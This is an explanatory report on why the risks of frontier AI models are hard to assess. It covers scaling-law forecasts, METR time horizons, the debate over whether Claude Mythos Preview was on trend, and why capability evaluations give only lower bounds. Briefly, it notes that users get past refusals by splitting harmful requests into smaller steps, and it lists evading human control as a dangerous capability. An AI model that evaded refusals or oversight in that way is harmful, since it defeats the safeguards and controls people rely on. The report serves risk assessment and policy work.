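# Why the Risks of Frontier AI Are Hard to Assess, and What That Means for Developers and Governments

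## What frontier AI is and how risk is assessed in other industries

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for. The same model may summarise a contract, debug a program and answer questions about chemistry. Capability means what a model can do when someone directs and equips it well. The models that count as frontier AI change as developers build more capable ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were frontier models in September 2026, but the leading models of 2023 no longer were.

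*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, defines a frontier model as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The researchers chose the word "could" because they wanted precautions to begin before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They excluded narrow systems, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, because their makers can usually foresee the harm. They also conceded that their definition was too loose to write into law.

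### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers begin by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet and filtering out duplicates and some harmful content. In the next stage, pre-training, they run this material through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer a little more likely, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands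 of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples of good answers, reward the outputs that human raters prefer and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer can verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results and safeguards, describes the same sequence, with training on public web pages, other datasets and text from other models followed by "substantial" post-training. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI likewise credits its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment (trying to make a model behave as its developer intends).

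People rarely use a model on its own. Developers connect it to search engines, memory and programs it can run, and with enough of this software it can plan and carry out long tasks as an agent. Developers also add filters that block harmful requests or answers. What a user can get from a model therefore depends partly on what the developer has put around it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

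Frontier models are hard to assess partly because developers train them rather than design them. The engineer of a braking system starts from a list of what the brakes must do, and can trace each function of the finished product back to a design decision. The developer of a frontier model chooses the data, the structure of the network, the training task and the amount of computing power. The training process then finds the weights, which determine the model's abilities. Nobody writes code specifically for unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi. Developers do aim for some skills, especially in post-training, where they may spend months rewarding correct code to make the model a good programmer. But no list of everything the model will be able to do exists beforehand, so people have to compile one afterwards by testing the model.

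For example, Anthropic saw early signs during the training of Claude Mythos Preview that the model would be very capable in general. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before it let staff use an early version widely from February 24, 2026. In testing, the model could autonomously find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely because of these skills, Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work. It announced the model on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

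Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes never release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among models that companies appear to have used internally first, and notes that a model may only ever be used inside the company that developed it. Anthropic's "Model 2" may be such a case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. An assessment that starts when a model is sold would miss such a model.

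### How other industries assess risk

Before putting a product into service, makers of aircraft, reactors and medicines also have to judge whether it might kill people, and they have developed routines for doing so. The international safety guideline ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose that one fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a year and would kill 100 people, and that another has a 1 in 100 chance and would kill one. The expected number of deaths is the same for each, at 0.01 a year. To know the risk, an assessor therefore needs to know both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

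*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the usual risk management process into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In planning, an organisation states what the product is for, where the system begins and ends, and how much risk it will accept. Some industries express acceptable risk in numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

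Identification is the search for what could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, engineers break a system into its parts and write down how each part can fail, why, and with what effect. In a hazard and operability study, they take each quantity in a design, such as flow or pressure, and ask what would happen with "no", "more" or "less" of it. They usually record the results in a register, ideally with the assumptions behind them.

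An example with invented figures illustrates the remaining steps. An aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and needs only one to land safely. Each pump has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour of flight. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the aviation limit. Then an engineer notices that both pumps depend on the same electrical supply, which fails once in 100 million hours. The true risk is therefore about ten times the limit. Calculating this risk is analysis, and comparing it with the limit is evaluation. The designers then mitigate the risk by giving each pump its own supply, and repeat the calculation to find the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation.

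The calculation looks simple because it relies on a good deal of existing knowledge. It assumes, first, that someone has stated the product's intended use. A drug trial tests particular doses in particular patients for a particular condition, and its results provide little evidence about other uses. US drug makers must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that this gives the regulator information about the product while its risks are least understood. Safety assessors also consider misuse, but for most products they can consider only the kinds a reasonable person would foresee.

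A stable design matters just as much. A hazard and operability study looks for departures from what the designers intended, so they must have intended something specific, and the product in service must be the one they studied. If an airline could double an engine's power by giving it better instructions, the original certificate would be little evidence that the engine was safe.

Assessors need to know how similar products fail, and they need records of how often. Manufacturers cannot fly a prototype for a billion hours to check that it meets the aviation limit, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts, which come from years of tests, maintenance logs and accident reports. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that practitioners in established industries understand the limits of their protective measures because they have watched them operate for a long time. Real assessments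 meet these conditions imperfectly, but assessors still have some evidence to start from. For example, a rare side effect of a new medicine may appear only after doctors have prescribed it widely.

### Three problems for frontier AI

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made the foundational case that frontier AI lacks much of this basis for assessing risk. They named three problems that, in their view, make regulating these models "fundamentally different from the regulation of other software".

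The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them. A model's average performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but a specific skill may improve suddenly (researchers dispute how often this happens). There are also too many possible tasks for anyone to test them all. New abilities can appear even after release, because users discover better ways of prompting a model, and customers may train it further or connect it to new tools.

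Even developers who know what a model can do may fail to keep people from using it to do harm. This is the *deployment safety problem*. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for wordings that get around the refusal. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that these attacks had become harder to carry out but still sometimes worked, for instance when a user broke a harmful request into smaller steps. Whether an output is harmful can also depend on context. A model that writes good advertising copy for a company can write it equally well for a propagandist, and the text itself may not show the difference.

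The *proliferation problem* concerns how fast capabilities spread. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Thieves may steal other developers' weights, possibly before release. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Rivals can also catch up by distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which about 1,000 examples were enough to pass on advanced skills to a model that already had its basic training. US officials have alleged that Chinese developers copied American models this way, though this was still unproven when Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against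 open models* (2026) appeared in July.

These problems make each other worse. A developer cannot write a safeguard against an ability it has not discovered in its model. If it has published the model's weights by the time someone else discovers the ability, it cannot take them back, whereas an aviation authority can ground an aircraft type. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to begin during development and continue after release.

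In their paper, they argued about risks that might come, and wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. That assessment soon became outdated, as Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview shows. The three problems were claims about what is difficult, and evidence is still needed to show how serious each one is.

### Safety frameworks, and two conclusions to test

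Developers have responded mainly with safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections, most often in biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A threshold is normally based on a threat model, which describes how the capability could lead to a particular harm, including the actors and steps involved. All twelve provide for safeguards on release, and eight describe conditions under which the company would halt development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also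 during development for one that reaches "Critical". The company applied this in September 2026, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it announced that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest abilities in that field. Unlike the limits in aviation, these thresholds measure what a model can do, which Ziosi and colleagues caution mostly captures the possibility of harm and leaves out much of what determines its likelihood.

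People who accept that the risks of frontier AI are hard to assess often conclude that developers have strong incentives of their own to assess those risks rigorously. They also often conclude that governments have a strong case for visibility into development, meaning the ability to learn what developers are building, what their tests show and what has gone wrong. Anderljung and colleagues supported the case for visibility and proposed disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection. They were less confident about incentives. They called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to give enough protection without government intervention.

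## Why a model's capabilities are hard to predict before it is trained

A developer can forecast quite precisely how well a frontier model will predict text before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training it, but forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. Risk assessment depends on this second forecast, because safety frameworks set their thresholds by what a model can do.

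### What scaling laws predict

The forecast of text prediction comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the computing power that goes into training it. A simple version is:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

C is training compute, the number of calculations in the training run. L is the loss, or prediction error, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, averaged over a large sample of text. L0 is the error that would remain with any amount of compute, since nobody can always guess how a sentence continues. Researchers find a, b and L0 by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to their errors. They then extend the curve to estimate the error of the larger model they want to build.

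If b is 0.1, using ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible part of the error, a·C^(−b), by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Halving it takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Each improvement takes far more compute than the last, but the curve is regular enough to use for planning.

But L is an average over every kind of text. A model can lower it by getting better at French verbs or football results, and the words that matter for a cyberattack make up a tiny share of the total. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a paper on forecasting task scores, points out that this averaging hides useful information. As models grow, the loss falls smoothly, but performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. According to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models trained with the same compute on different data can also perform differently on the same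 task. The formula also leaves out post-training and tools, which are added later and can greatly change what a model can do.

Even when a model improves smoothly at every part of a task, its success at the whole task may rise abruptly. An attack to copy a company's customer records might have 30 steps, all of which must succeed. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack about 4% of the time (0.9^30). At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 74% of the time. The table shows an imaginary series of models in which each generation makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

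| Generation | Success at each step | Success at all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 21% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 69% |

Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost none from the first two generations, and then a rise in the success rate from 4% to 47% over the next two. Real tasks are less strict, because an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. But success then also depends on how well the model recovers from its errors, so forecasters must predict that too.

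### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether real models show such jumps and what they mean. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and well above chance after that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Examples included multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks. If abilities do arrive this way, tests on small models give no warning of them.

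Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by the way researchers score tests. Many tests give a point only for a completely correct answer. When researchers instead measured the probability that the model gave to each correct word, the same models improved smoothly and predictably. The table above shows how this can happen, since the column for all 30 steps jumps even though the column for single steps, which describes the same models, does not.

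Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this explanation on models saved at intermediate points of their training. They scored the models on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy and by two continuous measures: the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values. All three measures improved sharply once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, so at least some jumps remain under continuous measures. To forecast an ability from the loss, a developer would have to know that level, and researchers find it by observing a model pass it.

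For risk assessment, whether a jump is "real" in Schaeffer's sense matters less than whether the model can finish the whole task, because many harms depend on finishing it. An attacker who has completed 29 of the 30 steps does not yet have the customer records, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. Partial success can still help a skilled person who can supply the missing steps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) responds to the mirage argument by saying that researchers have to consider how a metric relates to actual mastery of a task, as well as its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is still useful, because a developer that measures single steps in smaller models may see a dangerous ability coming, provided it already knows which task to worry about and what its steps are.

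### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

More recent work has tried to predict "downstream performance", meaning scores on particular tasks, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task scores stayed close to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the scaling trend.

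Newer methods forecast more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that uses a model's accuracy so far and its errors on individual words. On 66 tasks, its forecasts missed the true accuracy by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves. It also worked on tasks and model families that were new to it. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a simpler method that predicts scores from training compute and the amount of material in the prompt, and reports accurate results for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

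An average error of two points would be good enough for much commercial planning, but the error could be much larger on a few tasks, and those may include the dangerous ones. Llama 2 also dates from July 2023 and is far weaker than today's frontier models. Above all, both methods predict scores only on existing tests, so neither can help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also needs some early results on the test whose score it predicts.

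### Extending the trend

Another approach is to plot what past models could do and extend the line. The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the model six times on each of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

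Horizons might grow so fast because a model's chance of finishing a long task, such as the 30-step attack, depends heavily on its error rate per step. Halving that rate doubles the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing in a row, from about 69 at 99% reliability per step to about 138 at 99.5%.

METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR released an update with more long tasks, which lowered the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or a little over four months (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, estimates that the horizon has recently grown tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer increase their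 spending on reinforcement learning so quickly.

Estimates of the doubling time differ by almost a factor of two, and single measurements are too noisy to decide between them. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 at about three hours. From there, doubling every seven months gives about five and a half hours by February 2026, and doubling every 3.6 months gives nine and a half. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours that includes both forecasts. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so newer models will not show which estimate is right until METR has longer tasks.

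The horizon may also be a poor guide to how models perform on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and METR cautions that most paid work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of the horizon with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. A developer could therefore predict the benchmark trend correctly and still misjudge what its model will help a scientist or a criminal do.

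Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they have taken different tests, like students whose exams share only some questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80, and Epoch AI measures progress in points per year rather than as a doubling time. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among earlier kinds of model, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

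Because of that change of pace, extending the earlier trend would have produced too low a forecast. The line for non-reasoning models, which runs to February 2025, would have reached about 144 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the speed-up in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line. Skills that are hard to check automatically may have followed a slower trend, and these could include some that matter for biological risk.

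### Was Claude Mythos Preview on trend?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. The model is a good test of these measures because informed people disagreed about whether it fitted the trend. Anthropic wrote that the model's gains were "above the previous trend we've observed". In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "right about on trend" for a model of its size and computing power. He was writing about policy and gave no calculation.

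Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its earlier models using its own version of Epoch's index, built from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It drew one line through the scores of its earlier leading models over time and another through those of the most recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. By this measure, progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which of three models Anthropic chose as the turning point. The range is wide because the lines pass through only a handful of models. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it, and Anthropic noted that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score.

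Mythos Preview was a large advance for Anthropic but on trend for the industry. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate that converts Anthropic's figure to about 161 on Epoch's scale, though he adds that this is probably slightly too high. Epoch's trend line for early April stands at 159.6, with a 90% prediction interval from about 157 to 164. Anthropic had been behind the trend. Its previous best model, Opus 4.6, scored 155 in February, when the line stood at 157. Anthropic therefore gained six points in two months, which is about five months of progress at the industry's usual pace.

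Ball instead asked what one should expect from a model of Mythos Preview's size and compute, whatever its release date. A company that suddenly trains a much larger model will move ahead of its own trend over time while staying on the scaling curve. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the company's old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as evidence that size explained Mythos Preview's jump.

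The choice of comparison explains only part of the disagreement. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers. Such advances make a model better than one would predict from its compute alone, which does not fit easily with Ball's account. Outsiders cannot work out how much each cause contributed, because they have to guess the model's size from its price and Anthropic has kept the research secret.

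In April, Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would continue, but evidence from the autumn suggests that it did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against size as an explanation for the speed-up as a whole. It guessed that AI assistance with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The 1.9 figure falls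 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### What forecasters can and cannot foresee

Well-informed people did not predict this acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

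Scores on a single benchmark can move faster still. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A forecaster could have extrapolated almost nothing from the March scores, because they were all near zero. Epoch's general trend line would not have helped much either, because it rises by about nine points over those eight months, which is its normal pace.

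Broad indices are more predictable, within limits. Epoch projects a score of 170 for January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. That ten-point range equals almost nine months of progress at the current rate. The data Epoch collected up to September 2026 allow a small check on the method. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, while the highest score in the data was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, slightly below the line but within the interval for that date.

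Such a forecast leaves out most of what a risk assessor wants to know. Ball points out that people had expected for years that AI would develop expert-level hacking skills, which is why the AI Action Plan he helped write for the White House covered the subject. The trend lines, however, did not show when the danger would arrive or how serious it would be. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and two months later Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do so reliably. Over the same period, the estimated general score rose by six points. Cybersecurity is also one of the easier fields to forecast, because developers train models intensively to program and have many tests of that skill. A developer planning its next model can estimate the model's general score to within several points, but that score will not show whether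 the model will cross a threshold for biological weapons, how far into training it might do so, or by how much.

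## Why testing a finished model leaves doubt about what it can do

Once a model exists, its developer can test its abilities in a capability evaluation instead of having to forecast them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly and have to infer it from how the model performs on particular tasks, with particular instructions and tools.

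### How an evaluation works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran cybersecurity evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives enough detail to follow the whole process.

Evaluators begin by choosing a threat from the many ways a general-purpose model could be misused. In AISI's main test, the threat was an attacker who already has access to a company's network and directs a model to take it over. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because a model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

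The evaluators then turn the threat into tasks. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and divided the attack on it into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. It also used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a single skill, while the simulated network requires the model to combine many over a long period.

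The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators write instructions, connect tools, give the model time to work and try to remove anything that might hide an ability. In its biology tests, for example, Anthropic includes a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals do not lower the score, and reports the best result from several saved versions. Evaluators usually set a limit on the model's computing budget in tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the network.

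Scoring is fairly simple when a computer can check the result. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the whole simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But automatic scoring can still be wrong. Anthropic discovered that its grading of Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, had marked some successful answers as incorrect.

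Finally, the evaluators have to infer what the model could do outside the test, and this is where most of the doubt comes in.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Mythos Preview completely took over the network AISI built in three of ten attempts, which proves that it can take over a network like that one. Ten failures would not have proved that it can't, because the test might not have brought out an ability the model had. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

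Some of the doubt is statistical. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails n times in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

A model with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task will fail ten attempts in a row about one time in nine. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An evaluator would need about 300 straight failures to rule out rates above 1%. Low rates matter because an attacker may be able to keep trying. At the 30% success rate that AISI observed, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

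More attempts reduce this statistical doubt, but they don't show how the model would do with better tools. Barnett and Thiergart describe an older case in which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. Other researchers then built better software around the same model, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

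Developers would like to argue that a model is safe because it failed the dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart identify this premise in many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They accept a weaker version for human misuse, which is that if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out an ability and still cannot find it, attackers probably will not find it either. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a model without safeguards and the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, and they may never match the resources of a state.

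A failed test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger if the evaluators tried hard to get the model to succeed. It is weaker the more a different setup could have raised the score, an effect researchers have measured in several ways since 2025.

### Better setups, before and after release

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the problem to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and short notes. When that record grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model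 kept its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found a similar gap. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model scores at most 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize keeps the standard version so that it can compare every company's model fairly through the same minimal interface. For risk assessment, the higher score is usually more relevant because attackers can choose their own software. If a safety threshold had been set at 80% on this benchmark, whether Astra crossed it would have depended only on the choice of software.

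Users also keep improving their setups after a model's release. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an open model's score on a hacking test by more than 40% relative to its starting level, using only eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, or the equivalent, and no outside help. The tasks came from a competition for high school students and the model was much weaker than today's frontier models, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Even so, gains that take so little computing are a problem for evaluators, who can test a model only with the tools and methods available at the time.

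### How much computing to allow

A model may also do better if it can work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving six frontier models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long to process at once. The table shows the average gain when the budget was raised from its usual size, or the top of the usual range, to the largest tested.

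| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
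| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. In software engineering, evaluators already allow large budgets, so a small further gain is unsurprising. The HealthBench result is more interesting, because a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. Evaluators cannot apply a standard correction to old scores, because they do not know in advance which tasks more computing will help with.

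How much a larger budget helps also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones did. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer generations solved harder problems, and on most benchmarks solved them more reliably. They conclude that testing with a fixed budget can understate capability by more as models advance. An evaluator who keeps the budget constant to make results comparable may therefore miss some of the progress.

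Hacking is among the tasks where extra computing helps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

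At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators' costs add up because they have to repeat many tasks many times, while an attacker may need to pay for only one target. Evaluators therefore can't judge what a criminal would spend from a token limit that keeps testing affordable.

### Too many tasks, and too few hard ones

Even when evaluators give a model good tools and plenty of time, they can test it only on the tasks they have built, and the choice of tasks affects the result. A well-documented example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimate is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction because of which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. Leaving out the roughly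 15% of tasks that are public has little effect on most models' estimates but lowers the one for Opus 4.6 by 40%. When METR changed both its tasks and its test software in January 2026, its estimates for the same models rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Small details of a task can affect results in ways evaluators do not expect. Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, then repeated the test without the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the second test, which should have been harder. After reading a few of the records, Anthropic guessed that the model had recognised the two flaws as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were removed.

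More money would solve part of the problem. Suppose an evaluator built 20 tasks for each of 50 threats and ran every task ten times. At $10 a run, the computing would cost $100,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Designing and checking the 1,000 tasks would take experts much longer than running them. However much evaluators spend, they also can't write tasks for threats that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart note that models learn from far more varied material than any person reads, so they may develop abilities that human experts would not think to look for.

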